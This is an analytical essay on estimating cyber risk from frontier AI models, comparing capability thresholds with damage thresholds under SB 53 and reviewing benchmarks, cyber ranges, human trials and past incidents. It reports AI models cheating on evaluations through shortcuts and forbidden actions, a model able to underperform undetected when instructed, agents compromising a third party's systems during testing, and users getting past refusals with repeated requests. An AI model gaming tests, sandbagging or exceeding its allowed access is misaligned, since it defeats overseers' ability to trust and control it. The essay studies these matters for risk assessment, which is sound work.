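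A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online post about this line of work, doubted that the benchmarks were needed. The commenter suggested describing the model to experts in detail and asking them directly whether a given attacker could carry out a given step with it. The objection has some merit, since the SaferAI team acknowledged that some experts had found the benchmark task irrelevant to the step they were estimating. The team plans to add more realistic evaluations and data on incidents. But anyone can run the benchmark on next year's model and get a new estimate, whereas experts would have to be questioned again about each new model.

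### What each stage of an attack costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to require scarce experts or months of work. They propose tracking this cost the way statisticians track inflation, by pricing a fixed basket of typical attacks as models improve.

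To find the expensive stages, the researchers chose thirteen major attacks since 2010 and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the working days and direct expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. They priced labour at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10 percent of the total cost.

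Weaponisation (building the exploit or malware) was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and averaged 36 percent of the cost, or about $207,000. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and averaged 19 percent. Exploitation, when the attacker breaks in, averaged just under 10 percent.

These shares limit how much a gain at one stage can reduce the cost of a whole attack. If a model cut the cost of weaponisation by 90 percent, an attack with average shares would become only about 32 percent cheaper, because the attacker would still have to pay for everything else. In the invented example, criminal groups that kept spending the same amount could then make about 740 attempts a year instead of 500. Even if their success rate stayed at 5 percent, the extra attempts would add $240 million in expected losses, but a trial that recorded only success rates would show no uplift.

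This assumes that criminals are limited by money. They may instead be limited by a shortage of trustworthy partners or ways to launder ransoms. The survey is also small. Six of the attacks each got a full estimate from only one expert, and a single case can change an average greatly. Including the SolarWinds espionage campaign raises the average cost of the final stage, in which attackers do what they came to do, from $16,500 to $525,000. The method estimates the cost of an attack rather than the damage it causes, so it can help estimate the number of attempts and perhaps the chance of success, but not the mean loss.

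### Ability without the will to attack

Greater ability leads to losses only if the people who gain it want to use it. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) treated willingness as a separate factor. They looked only at worms that destroy or encrypt data, and for each tier of attackers they multiplied three factors: whether the attackers could launch such a worm, whether any of them would want to, and how much damage it would do.

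They identified one main obstacle, developing what they call an "elite exploit". Such an exploit works without the victim clicking on anything, gives the attacker at least administrator-level control and is effective on more than 10 million systems. Each cell of the table gives three estimates: the authors' own, the median of four cybersecurity experts and the median of thirteen forecasters with strong tournament records.

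| Attacker | Approximate number | Chance that at least one would be willing to release such a worm in a given year | Chance of being able to develop an elite exploit with a year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 1 million | 99%, 90%, 99% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Individual professional hacker | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85%, 85%, 99% | 0.1%, 0%, 0.5% |
| Team of ten experienced hackers | 100 to 1,000 | 4%, 60%, 90% | 6%, 1%, 25% |
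| State such as North Korea or Iran | 10 to 50 | 4%, 57%, 18% | 33%, 27%, 70% |
| State such as the US, China or Russia | 5 | 3%, 35%, 5% | 95%, 94%, 95% |

More skilled attackers are mostly less willing to release a destructive worm. Among a million hobbyists, somebody would almost certainly do it for a cause or to show off. Established criminal groups have reasons not to, because a worm that spreads everywhere attracts police from many countries, may infect the country that shelters the group, and leaves the group negotiating ransoms with thousands of small victims instead of a few rich ones. States risk retaliation and damage to their allies.

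A model that helps less skilled attackers could therefore matter more than the first version of the invented example suggests. By the authors' median figures, the yearly chance of a worm from an individual professional hacker is about 0.007 percent. This multiplies an 85 percent chance of willingness by a 0.1 percent chance of developing the exploit and an 8 percent chance of managing the rest of the work. If a model raised the chance of developing the exploit to 25 percent and changed nothing else, the yearly chance of a worm would be 1.7 percent. If it also made the rest of the work easy, which the authors think likely for a model that good at exploits, the yearly chance could approach 21 percent.

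Halstead and Righetti used that 25 percent as their test case. They supposed that a study showed a quarter of individual professional hackers could develop elite exploits in three months with a model's help, and estimated that this would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm alone. Survey respondents separately estimated the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, and their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed the same study result.

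The 25 percent result is an attacker-uplift threshold with a published damage estimate attached. SB 53's division of labour seems to require this combination, which OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks lack. But the estimate is rough. The paper's figure for the willingness of criminal teams is 4 percent, while the experts' is 60 percent, and no test of a model could settle which is right. The survey also ended in January 2026, before models improved sharply at writing exploits.

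The formula has a flaw that probably makes the estimate too low. It treats everyone in a tier as equally capable, so 25 percent means a 25 percent chance that all professional hackers can carry out the attack and a 75 percent chance that none can. If instead a random quarter of them can, and ten are willing to attack, the chance that at least one of the ten is capable is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94 percent. The paper acknowledges that, in retrospect, a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

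### Heavy-tailed losses

The mean loss, the last term in the formula, may be the hardest to estimate for cyberattacks. Losses have a *heavy tail* when very large ones are far more common than one would expect from the typical loss. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) gives the usual technical definition, that the chance of exceeding an amount falls more slowly than an exponential curve as the amount grows. The difference is very large at the amounts the statutes use. If the losses the criminals caused in the invented example followed an exponential curve with a mean of $20 million, fewer than one success in a billion trillion would cost more than $1 billion, whereas the example assumed one in 1,000.

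Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, measured such a tail in thefts of personal data. The chance that a breach exposed at least V people's identities was proportional to 1/V^0.7, and the exponent was the same for different types and sizes of organisation. A breach ten times as large was therefore about a fifth as likely, so each tenfold step up in size contributes about twice as many stolen identities as the step below it. Because these contributions grow without limit, the distribution has no finite mean.

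*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), which measured losses in money rather than stolen identities, came to the same conclusion for 2008 to 2020. The losses were generally of the "infinite mean type", regardless of the business sector or the kind of risk, which could make them impossible to insure.

Real losses can't be infinite because the world economy limits them, but the mean depends on where that limit lies, which nobody can observe. Suppose every successful attack costs at least $1 million and losses follow the same 0.7 rule. The mean loss is about $35 million if the worst possible attack costs $10 billion, and about $145 million if it costs $1 trillion. Changing this assumption about attacks that have never happened quadruples the expected yearly loss.

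The share of attacks costing more than $1 billion hardly changes, from 0.64 percent with the lower limit to 0.79 percent with the higher one. This stability is an advantage of damage thresholds over expected loss, and it matters for Google's threshold, which refers to "expected harm". Murray and colleagues also suggest that decision-makers may prefer the chance of exceeding an amount to an expected value, and that modelling the tail separately would improve their estimates. When their human experts considered the ransomware scenario, the mean of the resulting distribution was far enough up the tail to lie above the middle half of the estimates.

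The chance of exceeding $1 billion is still hard to estimate from past losses. The criminals in the invented example cause such a loss about once in 40 years without the model and once in 20 years with it. A regulator would need decades of loss records to detect that the rate had doubled, and by then the model would be long obsolete.

The tail of the loss distribution may also differ between kinds of attack. In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to complaints filed with the French Gendarmerie and proposed classifying attacks by how heavy the tail is. Company frameworks classify attacks by the attacker's skill or the model's autonomy. If one novice steals a password and another releases a worm, a tier based on attacker skill groups the two attacks together, although the worm accounts for nearly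 all of the risk of an extreme loss.

### Shared software and defence

Much of the tail comes from many victims depending on the same software. The loss from a worm also depends heavily on how soon somebody stops it. Halstead and Righetti estimate that infections by the 2017 WannaCry worm doubled about every 1.2 hours until a researcher found a way to stop it, which is roughly tenfold growth every four hours. Such growth can't continue for long, because the worm runs out of vulnerable machines and defenders disconnect the rest. Damage also doesn't rise in proportion to infections, because a company that has already shut down loses little more when the worm reaches its remaining computers.

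An attack may not cause the amount of damage the attacker intended. NotPetya caused damage estimated at about $10 billion, a substantial part of which may have been accidental. A forecast based on attackers' goals and abilities would have missed that part.

Defenders can use the same models, which can turn an expected increase in losses into a decrease. Suppose the criminals in the invented example would succeed 10 percent of the time with the new model against today's defences, but their targets also use it and fix enough flaws to bring the rate down to 4 percent. The rate was 5 percent before the model existed, so expected losses fall by $100 million a year. A test against a network with today's defences would still show that the model doubles the criminals' success rate.

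Murray and colleagues left such responses out because they thought attackers were likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That is plausible for small companies and hospitals that take months to install a patch, but much less plausible for makers of browsers and operating systems. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about giving vetted defenders a model four months before anyone can download it. The median expert and the median forecaster both expected this to reduce the risk from worms, compared with releasing the model to everyone at once. But respondents disagreed widely about how much, and several doubted that four months would be long enough.

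## What can be tested before a model is released

The usual argument for capability thresholds is that a duty that binds a developer before release needs evidence available before release. A developer can measure a model's capabilities by then, so on this argument the duty should rest on them. Damage has not yet happened, and a loss forecast depends on what attackers, defenders and victims will do once the model is out, which nobody can observe beforehand.

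Most of this holds up. But "measure" covers several very different methods, and only one of them directly measures what an attacker-uplift threshold describes.

### Evidence and damage before release

A duty to hold back a dangerous model requires evidence of the danger before release, especially for open-weight models, which a developer can't recall. Other duties require less evidence. SB 53 mainly requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, and a developer can do that even with a poor forecast.

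"Before release" can also cover a long period. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's rules required safeguards even for internal use of Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI therefore needed evidence before its staff could use the model widely. For the public launch, OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use the model for advanced cyber work first, and more defenders later. Such stages produce evidence from real use, although hand-picked testers are less likely than other users to misuse a model.

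Damage can also occur before a model is released. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, agents working through a hacking evaluation compromised a third party's systems. For an updated model, any attacks that people carried out with its predecessor would also be evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, but eleven weeks without an attack would provide almost no evidence about the likelihood of a loss that happens once in twenty years.

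### What each method observes

| Method | What evaluators observe | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Whether a model solves a set puzzle | Linking many steps, choosing a target, avoiding detection |
| Simulated networks | Whether a model completes a whole attack alone | Usually, defenders who respond |
| Tests on real software | Whether a model finds and exploits flaws in products people use | What an attacker could then do on a live network |
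| Expert red-teaming | What skilled people can get out of a model | A repeatable score, and what unskilled people could get |
| Controlled trials | How much better people of known skill do with the model | Long campaigns and criminal motives |

Only a controlled trial includes both attackers of known skill and a comparison group without access to the model. The other methods produce evidence about the model, and someone then has to infer how much it would help a novice or a criminal group.

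### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, a model must solve a security problem in an isolated system and retrieve the flag, a hidden piece of text that proves it succeeded. A computer can mark the result, so evaluators can run the same tasks on every new model. AISI has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time.

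These tasks test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps. A model that completes any single step 90 percent of the time will complete a 32-step attack only about 3 percent of the time if it gets one try at each step, but about 72 percent of the time if it gets two independent tries at each. How well a model notices and recovers from its failures can therefore matter more than its score on the separate steps.

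Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent on the expert tasks in AISI's advanced suite and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6 percent. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack, however, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to establish a real difference, but the results don't support ranking the models by their scores on the expert tasks.

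High scores can also overstate how well a model would do in a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may have seen published solutions during training, and that evaluators tell it exactly what to look for, which a real attacker would have to work out. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all five used shortcuts or forbidden actions on some tasks.

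How much the cheating matters depends on the shortcut. Reading the answer from the testing software is no evidence that a model can break into a bank's network, but finding a route the test's designers overlooked is what a good attacker does. A score therefore overstates the model's ability if it counts both as successes and understates it if it discards both.

### Simulated networks

A *cyber range* is a simulated network on which a model tries to carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's range The Last Ones represents a small, weakly defended company, and Cooling Tower represents an industrial control system. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reports on AISI's hardest range so far, a company network with stronger security controls.

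| Range | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's planned twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row make a success rate below about 78 percent unlikely, though they don't show that it would always succeed. A model with a lower rate would manage such a streak less than one time in twenty.

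Zero Energy has no planted route into its network, unlike The Last Ones, an older range whose designers planted one and so ensured that a solution existed. This difference matters more than Zero Energy's extra controls. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network whose designers had modelled the likely threats and reviewed its security, as a careful company might. The two Astra models found ways in that nobody had intended. Finding such routes is much closer than solving any puzzle to the second alternative in OpenAI's Critical level, new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

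The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At the $150 an hour assumed earlier, $50 would pay for twenty minutes of a human expert's time. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to hold out "for a lot longer". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the newer ranges, urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

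The result warrants caution because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9 noted. The head start makes "12 of 12" a somewhat generous figure. Switching off the safeguards was the right choice for measuring capability, but the result therefore doesn't show what an ordinary user of the public version could do.

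The lack of a security team in the test matters more for some victims than others. Five hours is long enough for a bank's overnight security staff to notice an intruder and disconnect the affected machines. Many hospitals and schools have no overnight security staff, so an unwatched network is fairly realistic for them. AISI has acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. A range that penalised alerts would show whether a model can complete an attack without being noticed, which a count of completed runs doesn't measure.

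A completed test run gives no dollar figure for damage, so the test is good evidence of whether a model meets an autonomy threshold but only an input to a forecast of whether it meets a damage threshold.

### Real software and expert testers

Evaluators can make tests more realistic by giving a model real, current software. A working exploit for a previously unknown flaw is unusually strong evidence of the model's ability, because the model can't have memorised the answer and the exploit proves that the flaw exists.

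A failure is harder to interpret. With 40 prepared tasks, an evaluator knows there are 40 flaws to find, but nobody knows how many remain in a browser. If a model searches for a week and finds nothing, the model may be bad at searching, or the browser may have very few flaws that anyone could find. Without knowing the total, the evaluator can't calculate a success rate. The result also depends on the choice of software. A model could do well against browsers, whose code is often public, and badly against the equipment in a power station.

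In expert red-teaming, skilled people look for ways to get dangerous help from a model. They can follow unexpected leads, which a fixed test cannot, and they often find the upper end of what the model can do. But it is hard to tell how much the model contributed. If an expert and a model build an exploit together in three days, the model may have done nearly all the work or very little of it. The result is even weaker evidence of what a novice could do with the model, because a novice would not have recognised the leads the expert followed.

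### Trials with human attackers

A controlled trial solves the attribution problem by including a comparison group, but few such trials of hacking exist. AISI commissioned the main one from RAND, which ran it from September 2025 to January 2026. RAND randomly assigned half of the 157 participants to work with AI and half to work without it. The participants, who included novices and people with technical backgrounds, worked on challenges in network operations, operating systems and finding flaws. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

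Most of the results were not statistically significant. On the easiest of three attack chains, AI raised the novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and the technical participants' rate by 5. On the harder chains nearly everyone failed, with or without AI. The novices gained most on the opening questions. RAND interprets this as a sign that AI helped them get started and stay motivated more than it improved their skill throughout.

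A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that AI had no effect, though it is easily read that way. Suppose 40 novices had AI and 40 didn't, and 15 of those with AI completed the easiest chain, compared with 8 of those without it. The uplift would be 17.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −2 to 37. The developer could not rule out zero uplift or an uplift twice as large as the one it observed.

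Detecting small differences requires large, expensive trials. A trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 25 percent. If each person worked for eight hours, that would be 17,600 hours of hacking. The organizers would have to recruit, pay and supervise the participants, most of whom would have some relevant skill.

The trial also measured capability and safeguards together. Half the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 percent of those needed at least three follow-up requests to get around them. This is the right way to estimate what the public could do with those models at the time, but not to test a model against a capability threshold, because a criminal who had found a reliable way past the refusals would have gained more.

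#### The retest with agents

The results soon went out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program in which a model runs commands itself instead of advising a person. Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, two models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to deal with frozen processes. In the original trial, people with chatbots had up to eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

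The retest had no novices and no control group, so it measured autonomy rather than uplift. But it has a clear implication for uplift, because even a novice with no other skills can start the agent. If novices without AI almost never solve a challenge and the agent nearly always does, the uplift on that challenge approaches 100 percentage points for any novice who can install the program. It is unknown how many could, and Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people would find it daunting.

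As models come to need less human help, cheap tests of what a model can do on its own can replace part of an expensive trial with human participants. Some of the trial is still needed, because a model that fails on its own may still supply the one piece a moderately skilled person lacked, and only a trial would show this.

In the retest, one model used the progress that a different model had left behind on a target, which reduced the time and cost of its run. An evaluator who doesn't restore the system completely between runs will overestimate the capabilities of the later models.

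#### Understanding code

A smaller human study concerned reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. It had 48 participants, half novices and half experts, and two test programs modelled on real software. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) reports that novices with AI reached the experts' level of comprehension, but experts were still needed to check the output. The models were least useful for detecting vulnerabilities, because false alarms damaged the participants' trust.

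That is uplift in only one part of an attack, because someone who understands a program must still find a flaw in it and exploit it. The finding about vulnerabilities is also out of date, since Astra was discovering and exploiting unknown flaws within a year.

The most serious limitation of these trials may be how long they take. RAND needed about four months to collect its data and published the results four months later. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be at the Critical level, which was too soon for a trial on RAND's scale to inform the decision.

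### The Astra assessment

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. The announcement reported "significant advancements" in coding and cybersecurity but gave no scores, so outsiders had to rely on the company's judgment.

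OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security rules. These included isolated test environments, limits on network access, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of all its work as an agent, including during training. The company also promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

More detailed evidence came on September 1. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data might have included some of the answers, so it built a new test set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. All 20 had become public only between June and August. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, using far less computation. It also found two previously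 unknown flaws and used them in an exploit.

Experts then led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working exploits, and OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

The new benchmark was a sensible response to concerns about memorised solutions, although 20 flaws in one piece of software are a narrow sample. The zero-days are much better evidence. It is less clear whether Astra met the threshold's requirement to work "without human intervention", because OpenAI said in summarising its finding that the model could work "without a person guiding each step". A person who picks the target and corrects the model twice has intervened without guiding each step. Experts led the assessments, and OpenAI didn't say how much they contributed. AISI's Zero Energy result later partly settled this,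 but it came out three months after Astra did.

OpenAI released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra, its first at the Critical level. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and strengthened the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would get through at least once about 83 percent of the time. This is one reason the company also monitors accounts and blocks some requests outside the model.

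OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, describes the evaluations used in assessing whether the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also had Critical cyber capability. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy at least as reliably as the model OpenAI had already classified as Critical, so any lower classification would be hard to defend.

### Low scores, high scores and "cannot rule out"

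OpenAI's August announcement relied on a principle that its compliance framework states more fully. According to OpenAI, some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". This is because most tests are easier than what the threshold describes. A model that can't exploit a flaw it has been shown almost certainly can't find and exploit an unknown one, but a model that can exploit the known flaw may or may not be able to do the rest. Astra's 100 percent on ExploitBench therefore didn't establish that it had reached the threshold, and the zero-days were much better evidence of whether it had.

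A low test score can be more conclusive than a high one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one in five models at a certain stage has crossed a threshold, and a test gives a high score to 90 percent of those models but also to 30 percent of the rest. The chance that a model has crossed the threshold falls from 20 percent to about 3 percent after a low score, but rises to only about 43 percent after a high score.

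The low score is informative only because the test catches nine in ten of the dangerous models. If it caught half, a low score would leave a 15 percent chance that the model had crossed the threshold. *Elicitation* means getting a model to perform at its best, with good tools, instructions and enough computing time, and capable models get low scores when evaluators do it badly.

*Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. Anyone relying on the first round could have ruled out those 17 models partly because of the software around them.

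Computing budgets have a similar effect. AISI limits how much text a model may process in some tests, and its researchers found that without the limit, success rates would be too high to reliably estimate how long a task the model can handle, according to Help Net Security. The model may also change between testing and release, so a developer may release a version it hasn't tested. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and warned that such improvements don't always require a new release.

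Evaluators also have to assume that the model is performing as well as it can. The OpenAI system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform on evaluations without detection when instructed to. This does not show that Astra does so unprompted, and a perfect benchmark score does not suggest that it does. But a low score now gives less assurance that a model lacks a capability.

Poor elicitation can also make a new model look more dangerous than it is. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's view that its tests may slightly underestimate open-weight models because evaluators hadn't tuned the tests for them. If a company uses those models as its baseline, underestimating them would overstate the new model's uplift.

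#### How a lower bound can rule something out

OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Taken strictly, this means a low score can't rule out a capability, because a model that scores 5 percent today might score 60 percent with a better harness next month.

The two positions are compatible only if the developer adds a margin. Suppose a threshold corresponds to 50 percent on some test, and better tools and bigger budgets have raised the scores of comparable models by up to 25 points. A model that scores 5 percent is then safely below the threshold, but one that scores 35 percent could reach 60. OpenAI says it uses "appropriate safety margins", but a published figure would let outsiders judge whether they are wide enough. Booz Allen's experience suggests they sometimes need to be very wide.

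Results from a small number of runs need a separate margin for error due to chance, because a model with a one-in-four chance of breaking into a network on each attempt will still fail ten attempts in a row about 6 percent of the time.

#### Who bears the uncertainty

If "cannot rule out" is treated as "has crossed," a company that did little testing would have to adopt safeguards by default, so it could not avoid them by testing less. Under this rule, OpenAI tightened security for Astra in early August, 25 days before it was ready to say that the model had crossed the threshold. If the company had waited for confirmation, it would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

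The rule will sometimes restrict a model that turns out to be harmless, and defenders lose a useful tool in the meantime. It also becomes less useful as tests become too easy. Sperisen and colleagues expect capture-the-flag tasks and undefended ranges to stop distinguishing between models soon, because the best models solve them all. Once that happens, a developer can't use those tests to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, and it will have to treat every new model as having crossed it until somebody builds harder tests. That may be the right policy for a while, but the threshold will no longer separate one frontier model from another.

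A developer could treat an inconclusive test result as a pass and still comply with SB 53, provided its own framework allowed that.

### Forecasting damage that has not happened

A model has done no damage before its release, but supporters of damage thresholds can reasonably answer that people often estimate rare losses in advance. An engineer may design a dam to withstand a flood expected once in 10,000 years, although nobody has measured the river for more than a century or so. Insurers price earthquake cover for cities that have not had a serious earthquake in living memory.

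The wording of SB 53 supports using estimates. The law covers "foreseeable and material" risk, which has to be forecast, and a forecast can be reasonable without being a measurement. OpenAI uses the same words in its compliance framework and says it already makes such estimates for cyber offence. A company that makes them for its own purposes can't easily claim that the law requires something impossible.

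Capability thresholds also require forecasting harm. The developer has to predict that zero-days in many hardened systems are dangerous enough to justify a Critical rating and that phishing emails are not. It makes this prediction once, when writing the threshold, and afterwards only has to test for the capability.

A developer forecasting cyber losses from a new model lacks the advantages of a dam engineer, who has records of thousands of ordinary floods, an understanding of rainfall that doesn't change from year to year, and a river that won't look for the weakest part of the dam. Even for older models, there is little public evidence connecting AI use to particular attacks. RAND recommends that AI companies and threat analysts build a widely accessible database of those connections. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to get from test results to real risk as an open question.

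An insurer can cap its payouts and raise its prices when a policy is renewed, which limits the damage from a bad forecast to a bad year. A developer that publishes a model's weights based on a bad forecast can't reverse the decision, and most of the loss falls on other people.

Even a very imprecise forecast can still be useful. An estimate that a model raises the annual chance of a billion-dollar attack by between 0.1 and 5 percentage points may be enough to justify safeguards that cost $20 million. If the safeguards worked perfectly, the expected loss avoided would be at least $1 million a year at the low end of that range and at least $50 million at the high end. Whether the safeguards look worth their cost therefore depends on which figure is used, and without loss data it is hard to show that a developer that prefers the lower one is wrong.

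Regulators could show that a company's forecast was wrong sooner if it included smaller, short-term predictions, such as how many organisations will report break-ins through a newly disclosed flaw within 60 days, or how long vendors will take to fix the flaws a model finds. If the company is consistently wrong about those, regulators have a reason to distrust its figure for the billion-dollar attack. The company would still need capability tests to make any of these predictions. Before release, such tests provide almost the only evidence specific to the new model. Without them, the forecast would be the same for GPT-5.6 Sol, which never completed Zero Energy, as for GPT-6.2 Astra, which completed it every time.

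## Real incidents measured against both kinds of definition

The definitions can be tested against past attacks without a forecast, because the damage has already happened and has been at least partly counted. Four well-known attacks had no known AI involvement, but they can still be used to test SB 53 by supposing that a model did the attackers' work. AI models did take part in four later cases, from 2025 and 2026.

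### NotPetya, 2017

On June 27, 2017, the attackers sent a destructive worm through the update system of M.E.Doc, tax software used by many companies doing business in Ukraine. The worm spread within networks using EternalBlue, an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency, and passwords it collected from infected machines. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back.

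NotPetya probably meets SB 53's threshold of more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The usual estimate of its total damage, about $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment, and nobody has calculated it from audited accounts. The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers. The shipping company Maersk put its loss at $250 million to $300 million and had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. Much of the total was lost business, but wiped data and software are property under almost any reading of SB 53, and property damage would need to be only a little over a tenth of the total to exceed $1 billion. The damage came from one poisoned software update, so it probably counts as a single incident.

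The conduct clause is harder to meet. It would apply if a model had broken into M.E.Doc and released the worm on its own. But if people had asked a model to write the worm and then released it themselves, a $10 billion repeat of NotPetya could fall outside SB 53. The worm would spread without human supervision, but it is ordinary software rather than a frontier model, and the model that wrote it would not have carried out the attack.

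Capability thresholds built around zero-days would also miss NotPetya. Microsoft had patched the flaw behind EternalBlue in March 2017 and the exploit had been public since April, so a model that supplied it in June would have given no uplift over public tools. The attackers needed skill to get into the update system and combine the parts. The High level in Microsoft's AI framework, which covers help with highly destructive attacks, fits the technique best, but it is written for attackers of low to medium skill, and the Russian military was more skilled than that.

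### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Criminals using the DarkSide ransomware got into Colonial Pipeline's network through an old remote-access account that required only a password, as the company's chief executive told the US Senate. The ransomware hit business computers, and Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution. This cut off nearly half of the East Coast's fuel supply for five days, and thousands of filling stations ran dry.

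Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in bitcoin, and the Justice Department later recovered most of the coins. The chief executive expected the repairs to cost tens of millions of dollars. The cost to the wider economy is much less certain, but it consisted mostly of delays, higher prices and lost sales. The fuel in the pipe was undamaged, and property damage was far below $1 billion.

An attack using a stolen password and rented ransomware wouldn't meet any of the companies' cyber thresholds either. It would therefore count under neither kind of definition, even though it was serious enough for the federal government to relax its rules for fuel-truck drivers in 17 states.

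### Change Healthcare, 2024

Change Healthcare, which passes claims and payments between American insurers, hospitals and pharmacies, is a real-life counterpart to the billing company in the earlier examples. The chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth, told Congress that criminals had used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. They deployed ransomware nine days later.

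UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and put its total cost from the attack in 2024 at about $3.1 billion. That figure is firmer than the one for NotPetya because it comes from the company's own accounts, but it leaves out most of what hospitals and pharmacies lost. It is about three times SB 53's dollar threshold, but may not meet it because the threshold counts only property damage. UnitedHealth divided the cost into direct response and business disruption, and neither category matches property damage. The cost of rebuilding wrecked systems should count, but the cost of notifying some 190 million people that their data had been stolen probably shouldn't, nor should the revenue lost from customers who left. Property damage would have to make up about a third of the total to meet the threshold, and the published categories don't show whether it did.

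The technique was about as simple as at Colonial. The loss was so much larger because of who depended on the victim.

### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

A cyberattack in late August 2025 stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover's British plants. The company's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), issued almost a month later, extended the pause to October 1 and gave no figure for the cost. The best-known figure comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyberattacks on a scale like the one for hurricanes. It estimated that the attack cost the economy £1.9 billion and harmed more than 5,000 other organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. The article links the attack to a loose hacking collective called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters.

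The £1.9 billion loss is about $2.5 billion at $1.33 to the pound. The Centre modelled it while the recovery was still under way and gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Wells (2025) noted that the cost could be higher if the attack had significantly affected the systems that run machinery.

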